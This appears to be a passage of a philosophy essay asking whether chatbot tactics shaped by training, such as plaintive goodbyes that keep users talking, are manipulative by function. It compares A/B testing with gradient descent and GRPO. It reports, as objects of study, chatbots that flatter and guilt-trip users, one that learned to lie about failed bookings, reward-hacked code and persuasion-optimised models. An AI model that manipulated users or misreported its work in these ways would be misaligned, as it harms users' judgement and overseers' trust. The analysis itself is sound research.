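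The two kinds of account disagree most clearly when training rewards something that the deployer does not want. OpenAI presumably deployed ChatGPT to help people, and it withdrew the update that made the model flatter them. If users' thumbs-up clicks reinforced the flattery because it clouded their judgement, then clouding their judgement can count as its function on a historical account. On a deployment account, the flattery is more naturally described as a fault because it got in the way of helping, and that description may be more useful to an engineer trying to repair the model. The abstract makes a similar point, that researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems usually want to know how a component contributes to the model's current task, which may differ from the task that shaped the component in training.

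Training history may not settle a chatbot's function, because the definition counts the purposes of designers, deployers and users alike, and these can conflict. A company may deploy a companion chatbot to keep people talking, while a user wants somebody to talk to for ten minutes before bed. A plaintive goodbye that keeps him up until two serves the company's purpose and defeats his. Function also depends on how the purpose is described. If the purpose of a cancellation page is to let people cancel, a guilt-inducing message gets in the way, and any function the message has comes from the company's wider aim of keeping subscribers.

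More seriously, the account makes it too easy to acquire a function. Suppose a software fault makes the confirmation button respond slowly, and some customers give up and remain subscribed. The delay helps keep subscribers, so from the start it appears to have the deployment function of wearing customers down, even before anyone at the company has noticed it. On a historical account, the delay remains an accident unless the company keeps it because it works. The distinction between functions and lucky accidents is one of the main things a theory of function is supposed to explain, so a definition of deployment functions that cannot draw it needs a further condition, even if the accident matters just as much to customers.

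The concrete may not help to decide between the deployment and historical accounts. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because harbours built with it survived, the minerals also have a history of selection, and Garson could assign them the same function on that basis. The accounts differ on the first harbour wall built with the recipe. Its minerals have a function immediately on a deployment account, whereas a historical account cannot assign them one until later walls are built. Similarly, a cancellation message that shames people has a deployment function on its first day, and the A/B test only measures how well it works.

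On the simplest version of the view, the maker's intention alone determines a thing's function. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls this version fatally flawed. The deployment account is less open to this criticism because it also includes people who put the thing to use, but it would change what "manipulative by function" means. A tactic's deployment function is what the tactic contributes to, which leaves open why the tactic is there. Someone who preferred deployment functions would have to replace the historical half of the definition with something like "and this helps the system do what people deploy it to do". That would cover the plaintive goodbye learned from novels, which the historical definition leaves out.

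### Manipulation and intent

Marcia Baron, who writes on ethics and criminal law, thinks that manipulation, like most crimes, has a mental element. In her view, this element consists of the intention and lack of concern that most philosophers require. The manipulator need not think of herself as manipulative or even be aware of the intention. In an example from Kate Manne, a woman gives lavish presents to relatives who neglect her, partly to make them feel guilty. She would not describe her motive that way and may not be aware of it.

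If manipulation needs a motive of this sort, the cancellation message can be compared to a mousetrap. The trap catches the mouse, but any trickery belongs to the person who baited it. The message neither cares nor fails to care about anyone, and presumably the same is true of the chatbot. On this view, it doesn't matter which of them has a proper function, since mousetraps have one too.

Manne's example also suggests a reply. If a woman can manipulate her relatives without knowing it, manipulation does not require a plan. Evidence that she wants them to feel guilty might be that the presents stop when the relatives begin to phone, or that she switches to complaints about her health when presents no longer work. Either change would suggest that the behaviour continues because of its effect on people. A chatbot can provide similar evidence if its pleas become common in training on users' reactions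 and fade when developers stop rewarding them. *Manipulative Machines* takes roughly this approach by asking why a behaviour occurs and leaving intentions aside.

Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent can answer that an unconscious motive is still a motive. The woman is lonely and wants her relatives to call. The pattern in her behaviour is only evidence of this desire, so finding the same pattern in something without desires would show only that the evidence can mislead. This answer seems fair. Unconscious motives undermine the idea that manipulators must know what they are doing, but showing that something can manipulate without any motive requires a separate argument.

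The requirement also excuses companies less than it may seem to. The manager who keeps the guilt-inducing message intends customers to stay, and if she never asks why it works, she may well be showing too little concern for them as agents. So may a developer who rewards a chatbot for long conversations without looking at how it prolongs them. On Baron's account, both could be manipulators, even though their tools are not. The case is harder when a careful developer's chatbot learns the plaintive goodbye anyway. On this account nobody has manipulated the user, even though the user had exactly the same conversation as a careless developer's customer.

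Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, avoids this result by starting from the person affected. He distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, and holds that someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has led him to believe that she is unfaithful. Iago wronged Othello, and that wrong explains both the belief and the killing. Othello's complaint would be the same if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. If Iago had been honest and Othello had got the idea from a bad dream, the killing would be just as terrible, but nobody would have been manipulated. The belief need not be false, since Othello could object to how he came to hold it even if Desdemona had been unfaithful.

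For the subscriber who was about to leave, the question is whether the message wronged her and whether she stayed because of that wrong. Answering it requires knowing how she made her decision. How the message got onto the page matters only if it is part of the wrong.

The reason a means of influence was chosen may well be part of what makes manipulation wrong. Klenk thinks manipulators are negligent because they choose a means of influence that works, without choosing it to reveal reasons to the other person. They need not intend to mislead, any more than someone who talks without caring whether what he says is true. This describes both a company that keeps whichever message prevents more cancellations and training on engagement, since neither procedure checks whether people stayed for a good reason.

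The description may be too broad. Suppose the winning message reminds the customer of the month she has already paid for, and the company chose it only because it worked. If that negligence wrongs her and helps explain why she stayed, the company has manipulated her with an honest reminder. Klenk can reply that some injustices are trivial and that manipulated behaviour is sometimes acceptable, as he says about flirting. But on his account, a company that wanted to avoid manipulating its customers would need to change how it chooses messages, even if it ended up with the same ones. The definition of "manipulative by function" excludes the reminder because it leaves people's reasoning intact.

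Of the three objections, only the copying requirement gives a reason to treat the winner of an A/B test differently from a habit that a model acquires in training. The two have the same deployment function whenever the companies behind them want the same thing. An intention requirement doesn't separate them either, because neither a message nor, presumably, a chatbot has the intention, though either company might.

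## What is selected, and from what population

An A/B test appears to pick a winner from a group of rivals, while gradient descent appears to adjust one model repeatedly. If so, the cancellation message was selected over rivals, much as the zebra's stripes were, while the chatbot's plaintive goodbye was shaped more like a pebble in a river, which grows smooth without outdoing other pebbles. *Optimisation*, an online essay, counts gradient descent as a selective process, but its readers were divided about this in the comments. One objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and neither accepts nor rejects anything. Another replied that it selects among all the small steps a model could take next. Both have a point, because whether gradient descent is selective depends on what one counts as a candidate.

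### A lineage of pages

Suppose the subscription service keeps testing after the guilt-inducing message wins in January. In March the marketer adds a photograph of the staff and tests the page with and without it. The photograph wins, so the page with the photograph becomes the control. In May she tests a shorter text against it, and the shorter text loses. By December the page has changed several times, though the service has never run more than two versions at once. The tests form a lineage in which each version is a changed form of the one before. This looks much like gradient descent with a few large steps that a person thought up.

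A population in a fuller sense exists only across companies, where many subscription services have cancellation pages at the same time. Designers take ideas with them when they change jobs, competitors imitate one another, and a page disappears when its service loses too many subscribers and closes. A guilt-inducing message could become common this way even if no company ever compared more than two versions. Finding the message on many sites would not show that this had happened, since designers also copy pages because the pages look professional.

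### Evolution with a single network

Gradient descent has more in common with trial and error than it seems. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) compares it with training a neural network by random mutation. The mutation procedure needs only one network. A program measures the network's loss, which is the error that training is meant to reduce. It then adds a random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², and measures the loss again. If the loss has not risen, the program keeps the mutated network. If the loss has risen by an amount ΔU, the program keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise goes back to the old one. Then it mutates the network again. The larger β is, the less likely the program is to keep a mutation that raises the loss.

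When the mutations are very small, each parameter *x* changes over time as follows:

rate of change of *x* = −(βσ²/2) × (slope of the loss with respect to *x*) + random noise.

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus noise that averaging over many independent runs removes. Over a short enough distance, the loss is nearly a straight slope, so about half of all mutations lead downhill. The program keeps all of these but only some of the rest, so the network moves downhill on average. If β is infinite, the program rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The network still moves downhill, but its average speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

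Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by simulation. They trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave, and the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. The average of 100 runs did the same for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The match is exact only as mutation size shrinks to zero. With larger mutations the network can still learn but takes a different path, and with very large ones it hardly learns. The result does not cover more complicated schemes, such as ones where several networks exchange information. It also does not make A/B testing a form of gradient descent on sales, because a marketer who rewrites a whole message is not making a small random mutation.

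A procedure that keeps some changes and discards others can therefore follow the same path as one that computes a slope, and Whitelam and colleagues stress that it needs no population to do so. But the mutation program builds one alternative at every step and discards either that alternative or the original, whereas gradient descent never builds an alternative.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, compare more candidates at each step by trying several small random mutations and keeping the best. They prove that as the number of mutations grows without limit and the steps become very small, the best mutation approaches, on average, the step that gradient descent would have taken. A modest number can be enough to learn something, although gradient descent makes much more progress per step. With 20 mutations per step, a network of 9,854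 parameters learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy in 800 steps.

In this sense, a gradient step is selected as the best of all the small changes the model could have undergone, which is close to what the commenter defending gradient descent on *Optimisation* had in mind. But the other changes never existed, whereas the plain cancellation message was rejected because 10,000 customers saw it and fewer of them stayed.

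Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, connects gradient descent to populations more directly. He objects that Whitelam's rule for accepting mutations comes from statistical physics and is of no use to an evolutionary biologist. He starts instead with organisms that reproduce asexually, mutate at random and leave more offspring if they are fitter, and he follows the average genotype of a small sub-population. In each generation, this average moves by

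variance of the sub-population × slope of the logarithm of fitness + random drift.

This is a gradient step with the variance as its step size, since selection shifts a more varied group further. Mutation keeps adding variance, so Grimmer keeps the group small by following only a random sub-population, and this sampling causes the drift. In the simplest case, the variance of the drift must equal the variance that mutation adds in each generation, minus any increase in the sub-population's own variance. Grimmer argues that gradient descent with this much added noise and small enough steps faithfully simulates evolution. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, also needs a change to how it carries momentum from one step to the next.

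On this reading, a model's parameters describe the average member of a population. But no computer represents the other members, and Grimmer himself describes the division into sub-populations as bookkeeping. The same equation can fit processes with different histories. For example, the compound interest formula describes both money in a savings account and bacteria multiplying in a dish, although only the bacteria reproduce.

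### Competition between answers

Rivals that do exist turn up elsewhere in training, among the answers that a model gives. Many developers train models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes as the workhorse for improving reasoning. Shao and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, independently of one another. A program or a reward model scores each answer, and the training software computes

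advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group.

The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a companion chatbot writes eight replies to the same farewell. Since a real user can receive only one of them, a simulated user or a reward model has to score them. Two replies keep the user talking and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. Subtracting the average of 0.25 from each score and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 gives the successful replies an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58.

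A reply's advantage depends on the other replies in its group. A reply that earns 0.5 has a positive advantage if the others earn 0.2 and a negative one if they earn 0.8. If every reply earns the same, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *RePO* (2025) points out. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes that update quality depends on how varied the answers are. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019) observe in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* that biological selection also cannot act on a population whose members are all alike.

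Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, take the comparison further and describe GRPO with a variant of the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. In its usual form, the equation gives the rate at which each type's share of a population changes:

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*).

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of type *i*, *r*ᵢ is its fitness and *r̄* is the average fitness of the population. Types with above-average fitness become more common. For a chatbot, *p*ᵢ can stand for the probability of reply *i* and *r*ᵢ for its average reward.

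Training by gradients follows a slightly different equation. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. To keep things simple, suppose each whole reply has a score of its own and training adjusts the scores directly, using exact average rewards. The probabilities then follow an equation that Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, set beside the replicator equation:

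d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ [*p*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ² (*r*ⱼ − *r̄*)],

where Σⱼ means adding up the expression that follows for every possible reply.

Suppose a guilt-inducing reply has a probability of 0.1 and an average reward of 0.30, and a plain reply has a probability of 0.9 and an average reward of 0.25. The overall average is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.255, so the guilt-inducing reply is 0.045 above it and the plain one 0.005 below. Under the replicator equation, the probability of the guilt-inducing reply rises at 0.1 × 0.045 = 0.0045 per unit of time. Under the softmax equation, with a step size of 1, the first term in the brackets is again 0.0045. The sum is 0.1² × 0.045 − 0.9² × 0.005 = −0.0036, so the probability rises at 0.1 × (0.0045 + 0.0036) = 0.00081. The guilt-inducing reply becomes more likely under both equations, but its probability rises more than five times as fast under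 the replicator equation.

The difference is greater for rare replies, because the softmax update moves each score in proportion to how often the model already gives that reply. Starting from a probability of 0.1, the guilt-inducing reply reaches one half after 44 units of time under the replicator equation and 133 under the softmax equation. Starting from 0.01, the times are 92 and about 1,080. Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the same weakness in a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The softmax learner was slow to switch because, by the time the opponent changed, it rarely played the move that was now better.

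The discrepancy disappears if training uses the *natural gradient*, which measures step size by how much the probabilities change rather than the parameters. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that natural gradient ascent on softmax scores gives exactly the replicator equation, and Otwinowski and LaMont describe natural selection as following the natural gradient of average fitness.

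A difference in speed alone would not affect what a tactic is for, but the two equations also treat ties differently. Suppose the chatbot says "I'll be lonely" 20% of the time and "Don't you like me?" 10% of the time, and both lines keep users talking equally well. Under the replicator equation, both become more common while plain goodbyes become rarer, and the first line stays twice as common as the second. Under the softmax equation, the first line's score rises twice as fast, so it becomes more than twice as common. Rad and colleagues find that in their model of GRPO, the good answer that was most common at the start eventually displaces all the others.

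The trained chatbot might therefore say "I'll be lonely" mainly because novels had made that line more common. The line's effect on users would explain why it displaced the plain goodbye, but not why it displaced the equally effective alternative. If the chatbot had zero probability of producing either line, this training could not have introduced them, because a reply that is never produced never earns a reward. Natural selection can likewise make a trait common only after mutation has produced it.

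### Whether the rivals form a population

Competing for a reward may not be enough to make things members of a population. Garson's amended definition also requires them to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects through a shared resource. An animal that fouls a waterhole while drinking harms the others, but Garson does not think it is competing with them. Members of a population may also help one another, for instance by driving another species away from the water.

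During the test, the two cancellation messages hardly meet this definition. The software shows each message to half of the customers, and neither affects how well the other does. They resemble an example that Garson takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, in which two strains of bacteria multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Lewontin counts this as natural selection, but Garson's definition excludes it. The messages begin to compete when the company decides which to keep, because the page has room for only one. The company's choice creates this competition, but that need not conflict with Garson's view. He wants functions to be independent of what anyone now thinks about them, and he accepts that people's choices can be part of the history that produced them.

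Cancellation pages at different companies may meet this test less well than two messages at one company, even though there are many more of them. If a guilt-inducing message keeps a reader subscribed to one newspaper, she has less money for another, so the newspapers' pages affect each other's prospects. But those pages and the page of a meal-kit company in another country barely affect each other.

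With a chatbot, the candidates for selection are kinds of reply. An individual sampled answer does not last beyond the update that uses it, but the chatbot's habit of giving that kind of answer does. These habits compete for occasions to be used, since each farewell gets only one reply. This is true whether or not training uses groups of answers, though GRPO adds a more direct form of competition by scoring each answer in a group against the others.

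In a full language model, an update that strengthens one habit may strengthen others too. Garson's definition allows for members that help one another, so the habits could still count as a population, but it is harder to say where that population ends.

The parameters fail the test. A model in training has only one set of them, which replaces its earlier versions rather than competing with them. The billions of individual parameters within the set are of the same type and affect one another, because the best direction for one depends on the values of the rest. But they don't use up anything the others need, and none of them is eliminated. Some training methods cap the total length of a step, so a parameter with a steep slope reduces how far the others can move, but even then every parameter stays in the model.

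Grimmer's imaginary population does not change this. He assumes that an organism's fitness depends only on its own genotype and environment, not on how common its rivals are, which lets him follow each sub-population separately and recombine them afterwards. The same assumption makes the sub-populations very similar to the bacteria in the test tube, so a process can be a mathematically accurate model of evolution and still fall outside Garson's definition.

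### Selection of and selection for

Even when a population exists, it can be unclear which feature of the winner mattered. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a thing from selection *for* a property. He describes a toy containing balls of different sizes, each size with its own colour, and several shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level, so the balls there are all the same colour. This is selection of balls of that colour, but selection for small size, because the balls got through the holes by being small.

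Suppose the marketer also tidied the page's layout when she rewrote the message, so that customers could see for the first time which newsletters they would lose. The new page kept 11% of departing customers and the old one kept 8%. The layout alone might have kept 12%, with the guilt-inducing words driving some of those people away. The company would then have selected the page for its layout, despite the guilt. Or the guilt might account for all three extra percentage points, or the guilt and the layout might each account for some. The test result is the same in every case, and it takes a further experiment to tell them apart. Inducing guilt is the message's function only if the guilt helped keep customers, though it need not account for the whole increase.

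Grimmer notes that without sexual reproduction the genome acts as an indivisible unit, so a useless gene can spread because it shares a genome with a useful one. Sexual reproduction breaks up such combinations, and the marketer could do something similar by putting the new words on the old layout.

A chatbot's reply may combine a guilt trip with the user's name, a joke and a correct fact about trains. GRPO gives every part of a reply the same advantage, so if the reply keeps the user talking, all four features get some of the credit. Over many replies, training can separate their effects if the features occur in different combinations. Suppose half of the guilt-inducing replies contain a joke, as do half of the plain ones, and users do not respond to the jokes. Replies with jokes will then earn about as much as replies without them, so training will not systematically favour jokes. But if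 the model nearly always sounds warm when it sounds hurt, the rewards cannot separate the effects of the two, and the warmth may be what keeps users talking.

What training selects for also depends on what the score measures, which may not be what the developer wanted. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted some of its rewards. As long as correct programs still earned rewards more often than incorrect ones, the model improved. When incorrect programs earned them more often, its programs got steadily worse. In that case, training selected for earning the reward and so selected incorrect programs, though nobody wanted the errors.

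### Where populations matter to function

A historical explanation of a tactic does not always require a population. A single lineage can meet the condition in *Manipulative Machines* that a behaviour occurs partly because of its influence on people. Suppose a developer used Whitelam and colleagues' program on one chatbot and kept the mutations that held users' attention. If the chatbot came to plead with users, it would do so because pleading held their attention, whether or not other chatbots existed. Populations matter even less on an account based on what the tactic contributes to now, during deployment.

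Garson, by contrast, holds that selected functions require a population. This requirement still does not distinguish the message from the goodbye, because the message competed for a place on the page and the habit of pleading competed for use in farewells. It does affect which things have the function. Gradient descent works on a single set of parameters, so neither the set nor any parameter in it gains a function from competition, but the habit that the parameters produce can. Whether that habit is manipulative by function depends on what training selected it for. If users stayed for the warmth and the guilt merely came with it, the guilt is a by-product, however large the population was.

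The choice of unit matters more on Millikan's theory, because a set of parameters that changes in place may not count as a series of copies. But her theory also allows for derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. Garson reports a suggestion by the philosopher Brandon Conley that a synapse can have a derived function, even though synapses do not reproduce, because the mechanism that prunes synapses has the function of producing ones like it. Training software might play the same part for a chatbot. Developers copy training programs that produce high-scoring models and abandon ones that do not, so the programs plausibly have the function of producing such models. The chatbot's habits could then have derived functions without belonging to any population of their own. But these functions would be rather unspecific. If the score was conversation length, the pleading would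 have the function of keeping people talking, and we would need a separate argument to show that it also had the function of clouding their judgement.

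## How many options are tried and what each trial teaches

A subscription service might test its cancellation page a dozen times in a year, while a chatbot's training may involve many thousands of updates, each of which changes every parameter. If a tactic gets its function from its history, this difference could matter. Perhaps training fits a chatbot's goodbye so closely to its effect on people that the goodbye can be manipulative by function in a way that a web page cannot.

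### The scale argument

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give reasons to think that scale matters when they compare gradient descent with natural selection. Both processes blindly adjust something's inner workings until its outward behaviour meets some requirement. The most important difference they know of is how much information each can absorb. Natural selection gave our ancestors' genes only a handful of bits per generation, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Everything also had to fit into a genome of 3 billion bases, or about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent can adjust billions of parameters after every batch of text, so a thousand batches can put far more information into a model than a thousand generations put into a genome.

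Yudkowsky and Soares think this affects what sort of behaviour results. Looking friendly helped our ancestors survive, but genes couldn't hold a complete guide to lying, so making people who really were friendly was a simpler solution. Gradient descent can instil huge numbers of conversational patterns, so simple solutions are less necessary. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could learn to sound hurt with one kind of user, tease another and let a third leave, without any general attitude to users producing these responses.

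A common reply is that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Breeders decide where animals live and which ones reproduce, and they have produced dogs that mostly get on well with people. AI developers likewise choose the training text, the tasks and the rewards. They can also correct a fault faster than breeders, who have to wait for a suitable mutation. If a chatbot starts pleading with users to stay, its developer can add examples in which it simply says goodbye. On this view, the capacity of gradient descent is an advantage because developers can use it to instil the behaviour they want.

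The reply is right about who chooses the reward, but people can choose a reward without knowing which behaviours it will favour. Breeders who selected dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, a developer who rewards long conversations may, without ever having thought about goodbyes, get a chatbot that pleads with users to stay.

A/B testing resembles breeding too, since the company chooses the variants, the users and the measure, so some of the limits on natural selection don't apply. The service can show a winning message to every customer at almost no cost, while an animal can have only so many offspring. A marketer can also use everything she knows about guilt before the test begins, but natural selection depends on random mutations. The scale argument still raises the question of how much information passes from people's reactions into the tactic during an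 A/B test. On a historical account, a tactic's success explains only the features that people's reactions helped to select, and the rest came from whoever wrote the draft.

### What a company learns from an A/B test

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a simple formula for how many users a test needs:

*n* = 16σ²/δ².

Here *n* is the number of users who see each variant, σ² is the variance of the chosen measure and δ is the smallest effect the company wants to detect. The difference between two groups varies by chance, with a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). By convention, analysts call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the variants are equally good. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires δ to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or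 2.8 in total. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/*n*) for *n* gives about 15.7σ²/δ², which the formula rounds up.

Suppose 10% of departing customers change their minds and the service wants to detect a rise to 10.5%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 10% is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the test needs 16 × 0.09 / 0.005² = 57,600 customers for each variant. Large effects are much easier to detect. About 1,300 customers per message would have been enough to detect the guilt-inducing message's increase from 8% to 11%. Small improvements to the winning message are harder to detect. If "letting us down" would keep 0.1 percentage points more customers than "letting the team down", the service would need about 1.6 million customers per variant to detect the difference. With 20,000 departing customers a fortnight, the test would take six years.

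After a test with two variants, the service makes a single choice, which conveys at most one bit. It conveys less when the result is more predictable, as it is here because most new ideas fail. Besides the third that succeed at Microsoft as a whole, Kohavi and colleagues list success rates of 15% at Bing, about 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* gives a rate of about 12% for the two parts of the company that run most of its experiments. If one idea in ten succeeds, the average decision conveys −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits.

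Large companies make up for this by running many experiments. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs over 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta hundreds of thousands. Even so, 25,000 decisions at 0.47 bits each come to about 1.5 kilobytes a year, roughly a page of text.

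Testing more variants at once yields a little more information per test. According to *TEA-Time* (2026), Upworthy, a website known for its viral headlines, ran 32,487 tests with 150,817 variants between January 2013 and April 2015. Choosing one winner from four or five headlines conveys at most about 2.2 bits, so all of Upworthy's choices together conveyed at most nine kilobytes. About 22% of the tests were unreliable because a caching fault showed visitors one variant at a time instead of randomly assigning visitors to variants.

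A company learns more from its tests than which variant to keep. Spotify counts about 64% of its experiments as informative, including those that reveal harm and those precise enough to rule out a worthwhile effect. A marketer who sees a guilt-based message beat a plain one might try a stronger appeal to guilt in the next test. The appeal is stronger because she predicts that guilt will work, not because of selection, at least until the new message wins a test of its own.

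Small gains can also add up. In *The Imperfections of A/B Testing* (Kohavi 2024), the former head of Microsoft's experimentation team recalls that the company tested 20,000 variants a year and that none ever improved its main measure by more than the 12% gained from Bing's longer headlines. Yet Bing raised revenue per search by about 20% every year by testing thousands of ideas and launching a small share of them. A cancellation page could likewise become very good at keeping people from cancelling through many changes that each make little difference.

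Some ideas win A/B tests by chance. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. About 80 of the good ideas will win, and so will about 23 (2.5%) of the 900 that do nothing. These make up about 22% of the winners. If each test has only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, more than half of the winners do nothing.

Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new landing page appeared to increase conversions, the visits that end in a sale or sign-up, by 337%. Only 82 people saw the old page and 75 saw the new one. Detecting a 10% improvement would have taken 41,642 visitors per page, and on generous assumptions the result had a 63% chance of being a false positive. A service with few customers might keep a guilt-inducing message because of similarly weak evidence. If the message had never changed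 anybody's mind, keeping customers would not be its function on a historical account, however many tests the service ran on other pages.

### What a gradient step adds

Whitelam and colleagues studied a mutation program that changes every parameter at random and undoes any change that raises the loss. It can be used to measure how much difference a gradient makes. Suppose a network has *N* parameters, and a mutation adds to each a random number with standard deviation σ. If the mutation is very small, only the part along the slope of the loss affects it, and this part is also a random number with standard deviation σ. Half the time this part points uphill and the program rejects the mutation. Averaged over all attempts, including the rejected ones, the network moves downhill by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Whitelam and colleagues derive that the loss falls by an average of *g*σ/√(2π) per attempt,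 where *g* is the steepness of the slope.

The mutation as a whole is much longer than this, about σ√*N*, because it moves the network in every other direction too. A gradient step of the same length goes straight downhill and lowers the loss by *g*σ√*N*. Dividing one result by the other gives the advantage of a gradient step over a random attempt:

*g*σ√*N* ÷ *g*σ/√(2π) = √(2π*N*).

A gradient step is worth about 24 random attempts for the 90-parameter network that learned a sine wave, about 217 for the network with 7,489 parameters, and about 79,000 for a model with a billion parameters. With a billion dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the steepest one, so a random attempt usually moves very little in the steepest direction.

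The calculation assumes an exact gradient, mutations that affect all parameters equally, and steps so small that the loss is effectively linear. It counts steps rather than computing time, although computing a gradient typically takes only a few times as much work as measuring the loss. It also does not compare training with A/B testing, since marketers do not write by random mutation.

The figure also exaggerates what training can learn from users' reactions. When a chatbot's reply keeps someone talking, training has to determine how to make such replies more likely and whether to do so. Calculus gives the first exactly for every parameter, but information about the second comes only from the reward. If the reward is 1 when the user stays and 0 when the user leaves, a whole conversation supplies at most one bit of information, however long it lasts.

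One user's response in an A/B test usually supplies much less than one bit of information. In the toy version of the goodbye, 60% of users stay after the guilt-inducing reply and 40% after the plain one. If the chatbot gives each reply half the time, a user's decision to stay or leave carries only about 0.03 bits about the difference between the replies, because most users would have done the same after either. In pretraining, every word that the model gave a probability of 20% supplies log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so a page of 500 such words supplies over a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares' argument about capacity therefore fits pretraining best, but pretraining is the stage least able to make a tactic manipulative by function, because the information it supplies is about what people write rather than what works on a user.

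A reward model does not remove this limit. It can score any number of replies, but its information about how people react comes from its pretraining and a fixed set of human judgements, so scoring more replies does not add to that information.

Training therefore faces much the same statistical problem as an A/B test. Telling the two goodbyes apart takes about 100 conversations for each, by the sample-size formula. If one reply kept 10% of users talking and another kept 10.5%, training on users' reactions would need tens of thousands of conversations to reliably favour the better reply, as an A/B test would. Training's main advantage is that each conversation counts towards many comparisons at once. One reward slightly changes how often the chatbot jokes, uses names, asks questions and sounds hurt. Companies can also run many A/B tests on the same users, which Kohavi says all good testing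 platforms support, but somebody has to write each variant and set up each test.

### Where the options come from

Several people have usually judged an idea before it reaches an A/B test. Kohavi notes that practically every idea in the figures on success rates had been through a discussion of priorities, where colleagues rated it highly enough to build. Companies also have more ideas than they can test. In one year, more than 58 teams at Spotify ran 520 experiments on the home screen of its mobile app alone, and the company says it constantly struggles to find room for more. Past test results and a manager's taste can both influence which ideas are tested.

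Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection sometimes finds deeper tricks than gradient descent, because it tries entirely different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed structure. A/B testing has some of the same freedom, because designers can propose almost any change. The service could replace its cancellation button with a telephone number, whereas training can only change what a chatbot says and does with the tools it already has.

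A chatbot's options are its own replies, so their range depends on what pretraining has made likely. Suppose a model answers one farewell in a thousand with a guilt trip. If training samples eight replies to each farewell, a guilt trip turns up about once every 125 farewells, and rewarding it can make it common. This looks like reweighting something the model could already do, which raises the question of whether training on rewards can ever create a new tactic.

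Whether training can produce new behavior depends partly on what counts as new. Suppose three things help keep users talking: using their name, mentioning something they confided earlier and pretending to sigh. At first the chatbot does each in one reply out of a hundred, independently, so all three occur together in one reply out of a million. Training that rewarded only the full combination would probably never encounter it. But if each element keeps some users talking on its own, training can raise each to one reply in two, and one reply in eight will then contain all three. The chatbot now regularly does something it would almost never have done before, although training only made familiar elements more common.

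The experiment by Williams and colleagues is consistent with this, since their chatbot began lying about failed bookings after only a few rounds of training. This suggests that the model could already tell such lies and that training made them common. The experiment does not show what much longer training could produce. Designers also reuse what already exists when they combine a photograph that won one test with a message that won another, and an AI agent that drafts variants for an A/B test draws, like the chatbot, on what its model can already do.

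### Training chatbots to persuade

Experiments on political persuasion can be used to compare choosing good replies with training a model to imitate them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and had them chat with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group chatted about something else, such as dogs or office work. A model's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

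The researchers had a large collection of conversations from the first study and knew their outcomes. They used a statistical model to predict each person's final rating from their initial rating, the issue and personal details such as age and politics. They then took the conversations with the more persuasive models and selected the quarter in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They trained the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 to imitate 9,270 of these conversations.

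They also trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations, to predict how persuasive a conversation would be. For each participant message, the chatbot drafted 12 replies and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This second method did not change the chatbot's parameters. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with one method, both or neither, so they could measure the effect of each.

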